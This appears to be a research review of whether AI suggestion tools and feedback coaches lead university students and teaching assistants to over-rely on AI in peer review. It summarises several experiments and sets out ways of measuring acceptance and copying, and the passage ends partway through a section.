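# Whether AI writing suggestions make university students over-reliant and displace their own ideas

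## Why students write peer reviews and what AI suggestion tools do

In peer review, or peer feedback, students read and comment on one another's work. University teachers use it in writing courses, laboratory courses, business schools and very large online classes. No teacher can comment in detail on several hundred drafts, and writing comments is supposed to teach the reviewer something too. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students have also had easy access to large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next from patterns in a vast body of writing. These systems can comment on a student's review, finish a sentence of it, or write the whole review. Education researchers have only begun to test whether this help teaches students to review or does the reviewing for them. Few of their tests concern review writing itself, so much of the evidence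 comes from related tasks such as essays and research proposals.

### What reviewing is meant to teach

In a typical assignment on Peerceptiv, an online platform that thousands of courses have used, each student receives a few classmates' papers, often three or four. The student rates each paper from 1 to 7 on the teacher's criteria, then writes comments in answer to the teacher's prompts.

Writing a peer review takes several skills. The reviewer has to judge whether a piece of work meets a stated standard, such as whether the conclusion follows from the data. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to find where it falls short and think of something the writer could do about it. Greisel, Hornstein and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Peer Feedback Practices with Generative AI*, a collection of four conference studies, attribute the benefits of peer feedback to this mental work. They also attribute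 the poor quality of many student reviews, which contain little relevant criticism, to its difficulty.

Peer feedback appears to improve students' writing, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* pools the results of 24 studies. Students who took part in peer feedback improved their writing by 0.91 standard deviations more than students who got no feedback, and by 0.33 more than students who assessed their own work. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.01 to 0.64, so the advantage over self-assessment could be close to zero.

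Those comparisons measure the combined effect of giving and receiving peer feedback. Yu and Schunn (2023) separated the two, using data from 243 courses to relate the feedback students gave and received on one assignment to how they did on the next. Both benefits shrank as the next assignment became less like the last one, but the benefit of giving feedback shrank less.

Yang and Schunn (2026), in *Beyond small gains*, looked at what reviewers had written for 12 assignments from 12 courses at eight US universities. In six of the assignments, students who wrote more words of feedback did clearly better on the next assignment than classmates who had started at the same level. In the other six, the link was weak. Yang and Schunn coded what about 50 long comments from each assignment were about.

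Students' remarks about content (argument, evidence and the order of ideas) were more specific in the strong group of assignments than in the weak group, though the number of such remarks did not differ reliably. Long comments in the strong group made about 1.6 specific points about content on average, compared with 1.1 in the weak group. They also contained about half as many remarks on grammar, spelling and formatting as long comments in the weak group. For example, one reviewer in the strong group pointed out that the beetle a paper described might reach North America by accident and damage crops there, while a reviewer in the weak group told a classmate not to start a sentence with "but".

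This is correlational evidence from 12 assignments, and Yang and Schunn do not claim that the comments caused the learning. Still, it suggests that a tool's effect may depend on which part of reviewing it takes over. A student probably loses little if a program tidies the commas in a review, but a program that supplies the remark about the beetle does the part of reviewing that seems to go with learning.

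### Three kinds of AI help

Nearly all UK undergraduates now use AI for their studies. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, ran the poll with the company Kortext.

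In the same poll, 61% of students had asked an AI to explain a concept, and 40% had asked for research ideas. A quarter had put AI-generated text into assessed work after editing it, and 12% had put it in directly, up from 3% in 2024. The question covered all assessed work, so there is no separate figure for peer reviews.

One of the studies in Greisel and colleagues' collection covers a single Dutch graduate course. Of 50 students who wrote an essay, reviewed classmates' essays and then revised their own, 72% said they had used generative AI at some stage. They used it more for writing reviews than for acting on the reviews they got. The course had taught them how to use AI for these tasks and supplied sample prompts, so the figure may be higher than it would be elsewhere. The students who did not use AI said they felt confident of succeeding without it and expected to learn more that way.

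The help itself comes in three main forms, and they leave the student with quite different amounts to do.

A feedback coach comments on a review that the student has already drafted. The model receives the draft, sometimes along with the classmate's work and the marking criteria, and assesses it as a piece of feedback. The student reads the comments and decides whether to revise the review before sending it. RiPPLE, a platform on which students write short study materials and review one another's, has a coach like this. Across 7,670 reviews, the coach's responses averaged about 300 words and were almost all warm in tone. Of its suggestions, 57% were about making the review more useful as teaching, 40% were about the writing, and under 3% were about whether the subject matter was correct. The coach therefore left the judgement of the classmate's work almost entirely to the reviewer.

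*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of coaching outside the classroom, reports that there is less research on AI tools that coach than on AI tools that write. It also says that reviewing is mainly evaluating and that producing text comes second, which matters for students too.

AI tools offer text suggestions while the student is still writing. The model uses the words typed so far to predict what comes next, as a phone keyboard does, but its prediction may run to a sentence or more. The suggestion appears after the cursor or beside the text box, and the student can insert it, adapt it or ignore it.

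A student might give a chatbot such as ChatGPT the classmate's essay, the marking criteria, a half-finished review or just a request, and it returns a complete draft or a list of changes. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how commercial assistants usually list many revisions and then ask a single question about whether to apply them all. This layout favours accepting everything, because that takes one click, while choosing among the revisions takes a separate judgement and action for each.

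Chatbots have no fixed role. A student can ask one to act as a coach, but can easily slip into having it do part of the review. In one sample prompt from the Dutch course, the student tells the chatbot that a classmate's argument is strong but seems to be missing something, and asks what specific suggestions to offer. The student makes a rough judgement and leaves the chatbot to find the problem and propose a fix.

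Greisel, Hornstein and Kollar compared two of these arrangements with trainee teachers. In both, the trainees first drafted feedback on a classmate's analysis of a teaching problem. One group then got AI comments on their draft. A second group got the AI's own feedback on the classmate's analysis and combined the best of it with their draft. The researchers expected a drawback to the second arrangement, that students might paste in the AI's passages without thinking them through. Of two comparison groups, one had no AI and the other received only AI feedback and wrote none. In the first wave of data, from 186 trainees, the four groups did not differ detectably in how recipients rated the feedback or in how well the trainees later analysed a new case. The expected drawback is therefore unconfirmed, but a sample of that size, split four ways, could easily miss a modest difference.

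### Reviewriter and Hamta

Two research prototypes built for peer review, Reviewriter and Hamta, show in detail how text suggestions work. Overlapping teams based at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and other Swiss institutions made both. Su, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewriter*, set out to help students with writer's block. (The tool is older than that date implies, since Hamta built on it in 2024.)

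The team started with 11,925 German peer reviews, averaging 220 words, that first-year master's students had written about one another's business models. They kept only the reviews rated above five out of seven for helpfulness, removed web addresses, names and other clutter, and used the cleaned text to fine-tune three existing language models. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of texts so that its predictions resemble those texts more closely. The largest model wrote decent German but took about ten seconds to respond. Two German researchers compared samples from the other two and preferred German GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

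A student using Reviewriter writes the first 25 words of a review alone. After that, pressing the space bar during a pause sends the last 20 words to the model. Eight seconds later, a continuation of up to about 45 words appears in grey after the cursor. The up and down arrow keys switch between three alternatives, Tab accepts the one shown, and Esc rejects it. The student can edit accepted text. Su and colleagues chose the 25-word threshold and the delay so that students would think for themselves first and irrelevant suggestions would interrupt them less.

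The model receives only twenty words of the student's prose, without the work under review, so anything it suggests about the classmate's business model is a guess based on what reviewers in that course tended to write. In a sample in the paper's appendix, the student began by praising the classmate for structuring "the environmental and company analysis well". German GPT-2 continued that the classmate "did little about the environmental and company analysis", then reproduced one of the teacher's template questions, which the team had tried to remove from the training data.

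Su and colleagues tested Reviewriter on fourteen students, four of whom had also helped with the design interviews. Each watched a video about a business that connects skiers with instructors and spent up to 30 minutes reviewing it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool 6.07 for ease of use and 4.64 for usefulness, the lowest of the five ratings. One student used the suggestions every time. Two never took a whole suggestion but picked up ideas or keywords, and another called the suggestions "utterly useless". Three students complained about the wait for suggestions, while two liked having time to think. One student complained that the suggestions came so late that he or she had nearly come up with ideas unaided, which is a good outcome from a teacher's point of view. The study had no comparison group and the reviews were not graded, so the results show that these students found the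 tool pleasant and fairly useful, but not whether it improved their reviews.

In *Enhancing Peer Review with AI-Powered Suggestion Generation Assistance*, Neshaei, Rietsche and colleagues (2024) kept the German reviews and the GPT-2 model but asked a narrower question, whether it matters how the suggestions appear on the screen. Their tool, Hamta, also waits for 25 words, then generates three continuations from the text up to the cursor and shows them after a pause of five to ten seconds. The inline version works much like Reviewriter. It shows grey text after the cursor, which the user accepts with Tab or dismisses by pressing Esc or typing anything else. The list version shows all three suggestions in a box to the right of the review. No key inserts them, so the user has to copy and paste a passage, or read it and write something of their own.

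For the experiment, Neshaei and colleagues recruited 31 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They were German-speaking adults with work experience, on average 35 years old. The study did not set out to recruit students. The team randomly assigned 18 participants to the inline version and 13 to the list. Everyone reviewed the same business pitch, for an app that helps friends plan trips.

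Inline users wrote more, averaging 318 words compared with 262 for list users. List users found the tool easier to use, rating it 5.4 out of seven compared with 4.6 for inline users. The two versions did not differ reliably on the other seven measures, which included perceived usefulness and how good people thought their own reviews were. The team acknowledges that it did not compare the actual quality of the reviews.

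Both differences are fragile. The p-values, .029 for length and .044 for ease of use, come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in one direction only. The researchers had predicted both directions beforehand, which is some justification, but a two-sided test would roughly double the values and put both above the usual .05 threshold. The length result is also uncertain because the word count includes accepted suggestions. If Hamta's suggestions were about as long as Reviewriter's, accepting one or two with the Tab key would account for the whole 56-word gap, and the inline users may have written no more of their own than the others did. Neshaei and colleagues prefer a similar explanation, that inline users can accept a whole suggestion with a single key, whereas people given a list are more inclined to compare suggestions and borrow ideas.

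These early tools ran on models far weaker than the ones students use now. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Neshaei and colleagues lacked the budget for its successor, GPT-3. Hamta's users rated the correctness of its suggestions at 4.2 and 3.9 out of seven, about the midpoint of the scale. Students can easily reject a suggestion that contradicts the previous sentence. Today's chatbots can take in a classmate's whole paper and the review criteria and return comments that are fluent, relevant and mostly right, so the wrong ones are much harder to spot. The prototypes are therefore better evidence about interfaces than about how far students will trust what a modern model writes. The same is true of a larger experiment on such suggestions, which involved 231 students and studied gender bias.

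### Four outcomes that people run together

Complaints that students lean too heavily on AI can refer to at least four things: over-reliance, copying, idea displacement and dependence. These often occur together, but any can occur alone.

Suppose Lena is reviewing a classmate's essay. It argues that new bike lanes made a city safer, because cycling injuries fell from 30 to 20 in the year after the lanes opened. In every version of the story below, Lena's review includes the same comment, that the conclusion is too strong because the essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes.

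Over-reliance means accepting AI output without judging it, so that flawed suggestions get in along with sound ones. Suppose the essay gives those figures on its last page, but an AI suggestion flags them as missing. Without checking, Lena puts the point into her own words and adds it to the end of a review that already contains everything she noticed herself. Her classmate gets a false criticism, but Lena has copied nothing, dropped none of her own ideas, and can review just as well next week without the tool.

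Copying means keeping the AI's wording with little or no rewriting. This time the figures are missing, and Lena noticed the gap before any suggestion appeared. The tool then suggests a sentence that makes exactly her point, and she reads it, agrees and presses Tab. She has copied the model's wording, but the idea and the judgement are her own.

Idea displacement, in which the AI's points replace points the student would have produced alone, is harder to see from outside. Lena learns of the missing figures from the AI suggestion, checks the essay, and writes the comment in her own words. She then moves on without asking whether a drop from 30 to 20 might just be chance, a question she would have raised without the suggestion. Her review may be as good as the one she would have written alone, or better, but it lacks her own contribution. If the same thing happens across a class, the essay writers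 may all receive the same few points.

A student is dependent on a tool if she needs it to reach a standard she would have learned to reach alone by practising without it. Suppose Lena has a feedback coach. She writes that an essay's conclusion is too strong, and the coach prompts her to give a reason. She rereads the essay, finds the gap and adds it to her comment. The ideas and words are all hers, and she has accepted nothing blindly. But after a term of this she may still give reasons only when prompted, while classmates who practised without a coach have learned to do it unasked.

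Researchers need different evidence for each of these, and over-reliance is the hardest to measure in writing. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, explain that the idea comes from research on decision aids, where reliance is what people do with a system's output and trust is the attitude behind it. In that research a recommendation is right or wrong, and the ideal is to accept the right ones and override the rest. There is seldom a correct answer against which to check a sentence suggested for an essay. To get round this, Tao and colleagues had a model write some deliberately flawed suggestions, which lets a researcher count how many of them students accept.

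Copying is easier to detect, since a researcher can compare the suggestion with the final text. But that check misses a lot. In the British survey, more than three times as many students had taken research ideas from an AI as had pasted in unedited text. Idea displacement does not show up in any single student's work, because nobody can read the review that Lena would have written alone, so researchers have to compare a group that had suggestions with a group that did not.

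Dependence takes the most effort to show because it requires a withdrawal test, an experiment that removes the AI and measures what students then do unaided. A drop in quality is not enough, just as seeing worse without glasses does not show that the glasses damaged your eyes. Only a comparison with a never-assisted group, students who practised without AI throughout, can show whether the assisted students ended up behind where ordinary practice would have put them. Some questionnaires instead use "AI dependence" for a psychological condition that includes emotional attachment, and Hossain and Nawmi call reliance "dependent" when a student hands over all of the writing, including coming up with ideas. A student could score high on either scale without anyone having tested what he or she can do alone.

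## How often students accept AI suggestions and how carefully they judge them

On RiPPLE, students review one another's study materials and a coach comments on their reviews, but students rarely act on its advice. In one semester-long undergraduate course, 433 students wrote 7,670 reviews with the coach's help and revised 690 of them (9%) after reading its response.

In a 2026 analysis of these records, the research team compared the responses that led to a revision with the ones students passed over. Students were more likely to revise after responses that were less accurate, described their review less completely, or were less positive in tone. The differences were small to medium. The team suggests that such responses caught students' attention because they seemed to need correcting.

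Other explanations fit just as well. A response that misdescribes a review may show the student that the review is unclear. The coach may have done worst on muddled reviews, which needed revising anyway. A less positive response probably contains more criticism for the student to act on. Some students may have followed bad advice, which would be over-reliance. The logs record students' edits to their reviews but not their reasons for making them.

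Khosravi, Pozdniakov and Noroozi, who reported on the same data in the collection by Greisel and colleagues, offer two reasons for the low uptake. Students earned marks mainly for effort in reviewing, so improving a finished review gained them little. The screen may also have made it awkward to return to the review from the coach's advice. The coach's warmth could be a third reason, since praise for a review gives a student little cause to reopen it. Students did not seem to dislike the coach. Of 63 who rated a response, 39 gave it four or five out of five and 13 gave it one or two, though these ratings cover less than 1% of the responses.

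Later work on the same platform bears on the idea that the screen caused the problem, although these students were writing their own study materials rather than reviewing other people's. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) followed 13,037 students. The platform offered AI help in a different way in each of three semesters.

| Semester | What the student got | Materials edited after AI help | Average peer rating, out of 5 |
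|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | A list of AI comments to read | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| Second, 2025 | An icon that opened a chat with the AI | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| First, 2026 | AI comments to choose from, then a chat about the chosen ones | 26.2% | 4.33 |

Uptake was nearly twice as high when students were asked to choose among the comments as when they got a plain list. Part of the gap comes from how edits were counted. With the plain list, Alsaiari and colleagues counted only edits that students made right after reading the comments, but with the choosing step they counted any later edit. The 2026 students also had a newer AI model. The ratings are hard to credit to the AI, because materials scored higher in the semester when almost nobody used it than in the semester with the plain list.

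The drop to 0.1% is too large for any of this to explain. When students had to open the chat themselves, they opened it and then edited their work for only 32 of 15,548 materials, though they may have asked ChatGPT in another window. Even in the 2026 version, students chose suggestions for 63% of materials but edited only 29% of all materials afterwards, so they left the work unchanged for more than half of the materials where they had chosen a suggestion.

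### Writing until the coach approves

An AI coach can change a review even if the student follows none of its suggestions. Hansen, Hougaard and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of an AI feedback coach on students' peer feedback quality*, studied a course at Aarhus University for PhD students who teach in the sciences and engineering. Each student reviewed two classmates' reports on a teaching project and wrote at least four comments on each. A coach from the company FeedbackFruits responded beneath each comment as the student typed. The software sent the AI model the comment and the marking criterion but not the report, so the coach could approve a comment that was wrong about the report.

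Twenty students had the coach, and 26 in a parallel group did not. Two coders rated their 396 comments from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The coached students scored lower on asking questions that might make the author reflect (0.09 on average, compared with 0.18) and on tying their comments to the criteria (1.30, compared with 1.44). The other five qualities did not differ reliably. Coached students' comments were about a fifth shorter and used longer words.

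The two quality differences are small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values of .031 and .044 suggest. Hansen and colleagues describe their tests as comparisons of 46 people, but in groups of 20 and 26, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of about 0.7, far too low to be significant. The t-statistics they report, just over 2, are only possible if each of the 396 comments counts as a separate observation. Each student wrote eight or nine of those comments, and someone who asks no questions in one comment is likely to ask none in the next, so the comments carry less information than 396 independent ones would. The team also tested seven qualities, which raises the odds that at least one would pass the .05 threshold by chance.

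The difference in length is more convincing, at about half a standard deviation. The published figures for it are consistent with roughly 90 observations, probably one per review, so they also include most students twice.

The researchers also did not assign students to the groups at random, but used two parallel groups in an existing course. Fewer than half the students in each group agreed to let the team analyse their comments. The groups rated their own feedback skills about equally beforehand, but the team had no earlier reviews from them to compare. The coach may have made the reviews worse, or the groups may have differed from the start.

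When the course next ran, everyone had the coach, and 62 students agreed to take part in a survey. The researchers coded 25 answers as positive, 24 as negative and 11 as neutral. Some students wrote a sentence or two more than they would have otherwise, and others found the constant updates distracting. A few relied on the AI's feedback instead of their own judgement. "I merely write until the AI accepts it," one wrote. Another sometimes stopped writing once the words "Good Feedback" appeared.

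Writing for the coach's approval could explain the missing questions. FeedbackFruits publishes a list of what it tells the coach to encourage, and asking the author questions is not on it, so a student who writes until the coach approves has no reason to ask any. This is a guess, because the students who described writing for approval were not the ones whose comments the team had coded. If it is right, these students were relying too much on the coach's approval rather than its suggestions, and a count of accepted suggestions would miss that over-reliance.

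*Constructive by Design?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a similar coach in an undergraduate course at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. In preliminary results from a survey of 72 students, most said they had used the coach's suggestions to make their feedback more specific and critical, and they found its advice justified and useful. But qualitative data suggested that students treated the coach as a checklist to get through and thought less for themselves. Usage logs would help check the survey answers, since the RiPPLE students also liked their coach but seldom acted on its advice.

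### Teaching assistants who receive AI drafts

Teaching assistants are paid to comment on students' work, and many are students themselves. They usually know the subject better than a peer reviewer and have had some training, so they probably judge AI suggestions more carefully than an ordinary class would. Two field experiments published in 2026 gave teaching assistants AI-drafted feedback, and each involved 11 of them.

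*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in an introductory economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. The teaching assistants who gave feedback had all earned an A or A+ in the course. For each of the teacher's marking criteria, about 35 per essay, a tool called FeedbackWriter uses the AI model GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay meets the criterion, and draft a comment. The assistant sees this draft beside a stock comment from earlier years. The box for the final comment starts empty, so the student receives a comment only if the assistant inserts or writes one. About half the students got feedback this way on the first assignment, and the rest on the second. For each group's other assignment, the assistants had the same criteria and stock comments but no AI.

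Across 703 essays, the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest. Of their 6,121 comments, 51% started as an AI draft and 22% as a stock comment. They edited 806 (18%) of these after inserting them. Some edits pointed the student to a particular passage, some added a hint where the AI's question was too vague, and others shortened the comment because students skip long ones.

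The assistants told interviewers that they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They said they noticed quickly when the AI wrongly marked a criterion as unmet, but were likely to read on when it wrongly marked one as met. One said, "I might skip over something." A student reviewer reading a coach's praise is in the same position but has less knowledge to judge it with.

Students who got the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% for the others, and Lu and colleagues estimated the adjusted difference at half a standard deviation. However, GPT-4o scored the essays using the same procedure that FeedbackWriter used to judge the drafts, so the AI-assisted students had in effect been advised by the system that scored them. A human expert who marked 60 essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of judgements,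 which supports the scores, but they may still favour essays that fit the model's reading of the criteria. The two grods did about equally well (59% and 56%) on a test the day after the final draft was due, which people marked without knowing who had received which feedback. Using the AI did not save the assistants any time.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) examines a Princeton machine learning course where, unlike at Michigan, giving feedback was optional for assistants, and they had rarely given it. The study included 88 students and 11 assistants, seven of them graduate students and four undergraduates. Assistants graded each answer and then pressed a button, which brought up a draft comment for a randomly chosen half of the answers. They could send, edit or ignore the draft. The instructors wanted the grade settled first so that the draft could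 not influence it.

When assistants had an AI draft, they commented on about a third of answers, 10.8 percentage points more than without one. They used the draft in 54% of the comments they wrote. Many of these comments were edited versions of the draft, and the wording shared between drafts and final comments averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students who rated the comments found them about as useful as those written without AI (3.48 and 3.47 out of five). Three course experts compared 105 matched pairs without knowing which comments had AI help. They preferred the assisted comment in 65 pairs and the unassisted one in four, and saw no difference in 36. Most preferences were mild, usually because the experts found the assisted comment more specific. Assistants spent about ten seconds longer on each answer when they had a draft.

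Assistants did not use the drafts more when they thought the drafts were better. Graduate assistants used a draft in 82% of their comments and rated the drafts 2.8 out of five, while undergraduates used one in 41% and rated them 3.25. Assistants found drafts more helpful for answers that contained mistakes, but used them slightly less often for those answers. Over the four homework assignments, the share of comments that used a draft rose from 60% to 78%, then fell to 43% and 34%. Part of the fall was due to fatigue. One assistant said that near the end of the semester they stopped reading the drafts and just graded.

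In 3.9% of cases, assistants said after reading the draft that they would have given a lower grade. Several said they went back and found a mistake they had missed. Mahinpei and colleagues did not design this measure to show how often the AI was right, so some assistants may have deferred to a draft that was wrong.

### Why some people accept more than others

Students know that AI makes mistakes, but many don't check its output. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* reports on a survey in which 85% of students who use AI had found problems in its output, most often factual errors. Only 15% said they always verify the output, while 28% said they usually do and 19% said they rarely or never do. The survey covered AI use in general, not peer reviews, and students may overstate how careful they are.

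People are probably more likely to use a suggestion if they haven't written anything yet. A coach's advice arrives after the review is finished, so acting on it means reopening the work, whereas a draft comment fills an empty box. The Princeton experiment supports this. It randomised which answers came with a draft comment, and the assistants commented on more of the answers that had one. Several assistants said they already knew what was wrong with an answer but struggled to put it into words, and the draft did that for them.

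The assistants used about 13% of the AI drafts on offer at Michigan and 18% at Princeton, not so far above the 9% that RiPPLE students took up. The assistants' roughly 50% uptake is a share of the comments they wrote, not of the drafts on offer, so it isn't comparable with the RiPPLE figure.

People also weigh the effort of accepting a suggestion against the effort of checking it. Accepting a text suggestion may take one key, while checking it means going back to the classmate's essay. A coach's advice, such as "give an example", takes more effort to follow than to check, because a student can't paste it in and has to do the work or ignore the advice. FeedbackWriter made checking easier by highlighting the sentences behind each judgement, but the assistants still spent as long on each essay as they did without AI, and those at Princeton spent longer. One Princeton assistant said that proofreading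 the drafts slowed the work down. Checking uses up much of the time that the writing would have taken, so the easiest way for students to save time with AI is to skip the checking.

Confidence also affects how often students accept AI suggestions, though not always in the same direction. *The value of GenAI for peer feedback provision* (2025) reports that just over half of the students in the Dutch graduate course described earlier chose not to use AI for their peer reviews, mainly because they expected to learn more without it. It would be odd to call that a failure to take good advice. At Princeton, however, the graduate assistants used drafts twice as often as the undergraduates. People may accept more suggestions because they know the material well enough to check a draft at a glance or because they know it too poorly to think of anything better, and these cases would look the same in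 a log.

A tool's apparent authority may explain why some of the Aarhus students wrote for the coach's approval. Hansen and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted an assessment more when told that an AI had written it. Other evidence suggests that students are more sceptical. In Open Forum's *How students use – and abuse – AI*, researchers describe their survey at Australian universities, where 49% of students were using AI for feedback on their work and found it helpful but not trustworthy. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who did not know who had written the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments but less than 20% of their instructors'.

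These findings may differ because an AI's authority depends partly on where it appears. Students expect advice of uneven quality from a chatbot, but a coach on the university's own platform that labels a comment "Good Feedback" seems more like a marker. One Aarhus student admitted to spending extra time trying to get a good "grade" from the coach. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the setting while keeping the advice the same.

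### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An overall acceptance rate cannot show over-reliance because it counts sound and flawed suggestions together. Suppose two students, Lena and Omar, each get ten suggestions for a review of an essay, eight sound and two flawed. Lena checks all ten against the essay and accepts the eight sound ones. Omar accepts the first eight without rereading the essay, and these include both flawed ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%.

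In general, the rate is made up like this:

acceptance rate = (share of suggestions that are sound × how often the student accepts a sound one) + (share that are flawed × how often the student accepts a flawed one)

The overall acceptance rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for Lena and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 for Omar. Subtracting the acceptance rate for flawed suggestions from the rate for sound ones gives a measure of judgement. It is 1 for Lena, who accepts every sound suggestion and no flawed one. It is −0.25 for Omar, which is worse than the average of 0 he would get by accepting suggestions at random. Calculating this measure requires knowing which suggestions were flawed, which is why Tao and colleagues planted flawed ones in their experiment on written justifications.

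Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a third student misses good advice because he never opens the panel, while a fourth rightly accepts nothing because her review already makes every sound point on the list. The 9% rate on RiPPLE could reflect any mixture of the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to rate each piece of the coach's advice, decide whether the review needed it, and then see what the student did. The tired Princeton assistant is a clear case of neglect, since nobody can judge drafts without reading them, but a chart of falling uptake would make that assistant look increasingly independent.

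Alsaiari and colleagues state that their measure records whether a student makes an edit after receiving advice, but does not establish that the student used a particular suggestion. A student could read the advice, fix an unrelated typo and count as an adopter. Another could leave this week's review unchanged but remember the advice next week, and would not count.

In the Michigan trial, the human expert disagreed with about 15% of the AI's judgements, while the assistants reversed 11.3%. If every reversal was correct, the assistants missed roughly a quarter of the AI's errors. This is only an estimate, because the expert read a small sample and a careful assistant might fairly have disagreed with the expert. The assistants had top marks in the subject, training in feedback and a stated habit of judging first, so students reviewing an essay on a topic they met three weeks ago would probably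 miss more.

### When the suggestions get better

More accurate suggestions make checking less worthwhile. A student who spends a minute checking each suggestion will find a mistake about every five minutes if one suggestion in five is flawed, but only about every fifty minutes if one in fifty is. Once suggestions are accurate enough, a student who cares only about the quality of this week's review can reasonably stop checking, and the classmate who receives the review may be no worse off.

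That calculation leaves out the purpose of peer review in a course, which is for students to practise judging work against a standard. If the suggestions were nearly perfect, Omar could accept them all and hand in a review almost as good as Lena's without practising that judgement. His over-reliance would mainly harm his own learning. It would do less harm to the reader and be harder for a teacher to notice.

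Accurate suggestions can also improve judgement. The assistants in both experiments used the AI as a second opinion, and some went back to an essay because its assessment differed from theirs. This works only if people have their own opinion to compare with the AI's, which the Princeton team ensured by showing drafts after grading.

Better models may not remove the most important mistakes. When Lu and colleagues gave the expert's 60 essays to two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with the expert rose only from 84.6% to just under 86%. Changing the instructions seems to have helped more. On first drafts, assistants reversed an average of 4.7 of the AI's judgements per essay in the first assignment and only 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer marking criteria, which spelled out course terms and how much explanation an essay needed. The assistants who used the tool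 on the second assignment had worked without it on the first, so the drop wasn't simply a result of them growing careless as they got used to it. But they may have been less careful to begin with, or the second assignment may have been easier to judge.

The criteria matter because a general model has no information about what a particular course has taught. One criterion required students to say that almond milk and oat milk are "substitutes in consumption". The AI often accepted plain "substitutes", which is good enough in most conversations but not in that course. The Michigan instructors spent months refining the tool and its criteria, and a student who pastes a classmate's essay into a chatbot probably supplies much less detail. The chatbot's wrong answers will then tend to be reasonable, and the student can spot them only by knowing what the course expects.

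## How much of the AI's wording students keep

A student who accepts a suggestion may keep it as it is, change a word or two, or rewrite it completely. An acceptance rate counts all three the same. To tell them apart, researchers log what students insert and later change, count the words that the suggestion and the finished text share, or estimate how similar the two are in meaning.

### How researchers measure copying

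The most direct evidence comes from writing software that logs every keystroke and paste, which lets a researcher trace a passage back to the AI and see which of its words the student deleted. But a student who retypes a suggestion leaves much the same log as one who thought of the sentence without help.

Comparing the two texts catches the retyping. One way is to break both into overlapping runs of three words and count the matches:

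three-word overlap = three-word sequences in the student's text that also occur in the suggestion ÷ all three-word sequences in the student's text

Suppose a tool offers Lena this sentence for her review of the bike-lane essay: "The conclusion is too strong because the essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes." It has 16 words and therefore 14 three-word sequences, starting with "the conclusion is" and "conclusion is too". The table gives three things she might write after reading the suggestion. The last column uses a simpler measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either.

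| What Lena writes | Shared sequences | Three-word overlap | Single-word overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The conclusion is too strong because the essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes." | 14 of 14 | 100% | 100% |
| "Your conclusion is too strong because the essay has no figures for streets without bike lanes." | 10 of 14 | 71% | 82% |
| "Injuries may have dropped all over the city that year, so you need to compare these roads with ones that never got a cycle path." | 0 of 23 | 0% | 3% |

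In the second version Lena changes only two words, but this breaks four sequences, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to three sequences. In the third version she still makes the AI's point that the essay needs a comparison with streets that have no bike lanes, but both measures are at or near zero, as they would be if she had never seen the suggestion.

The result also depends on what the researcher divides by. If Lena pastes the sentence unchanged into a 300-word review that is otherwise her own, 14 of the review's 298 sequences match the suggestion, or about 5%. Dividing by the 14 sequences in the suggestion gives 100%. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much of the suggestion she kept.

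Researchers try to detect the third version by measuring similarity in meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researchers calculate how closely the lists agree. Lena's reworded sentence would probably score fairly high, but so would a sentence by a student who noticed the missing comparison unaided. Any two reviews of this essay will also be somewhat similar because both will discuss bike lanes and injuries. To interpret a high score, researchers therefore need to know how high people score when they haven't seen the suggestion.

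*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of reviews written for academic conferences, compares reviews by the points they make. When a language model polished the wording of two reviews of the same paper, the overlap between their points rose by only 0.5 percentage points. A program for detecting AI text failed to flag 60.5% of the polished reviews. The study did not test reviewers who take their points from a model and put them into their own words. A detector could not catch these reviewers, because they wrote the text themselves.

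### What 47 online writers took from a suggestion

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how similar people's writing is to an AI text they have not seen, as a baseline. They recruited 54 people through Prolific and excluded seven who had used outside AI tools. The remaining 47 read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years".

Everyone did two writing tasks, one with AI help and one without. In the analysis task they judged whether Bob was wise to keep the appointment, and in the synthesis task they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. For the analysis, the AI help was a complete answer of about 150 words. For the synthesis, it was an outline of about 55 words with five steps and a suggested focus. Everyone who got help on a task saw the same text. The researchers had checked these texts for errors, so the experiment could not show whether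 people accept flawed advice.

Welzel and Vincent scored how similar every answer was to the AI text for its task, including answers by people who had not seen that text. Their four measures were single-word overlap, structure, meaning and tone. The structure measure labels each word with its part of speech and compares the labelled words, so it partly counts shared words again. The meaning measure compares lists of numbers in the way described above. The tone measure checks whether the two texts have positive, negative and neutral sentences in the same places.

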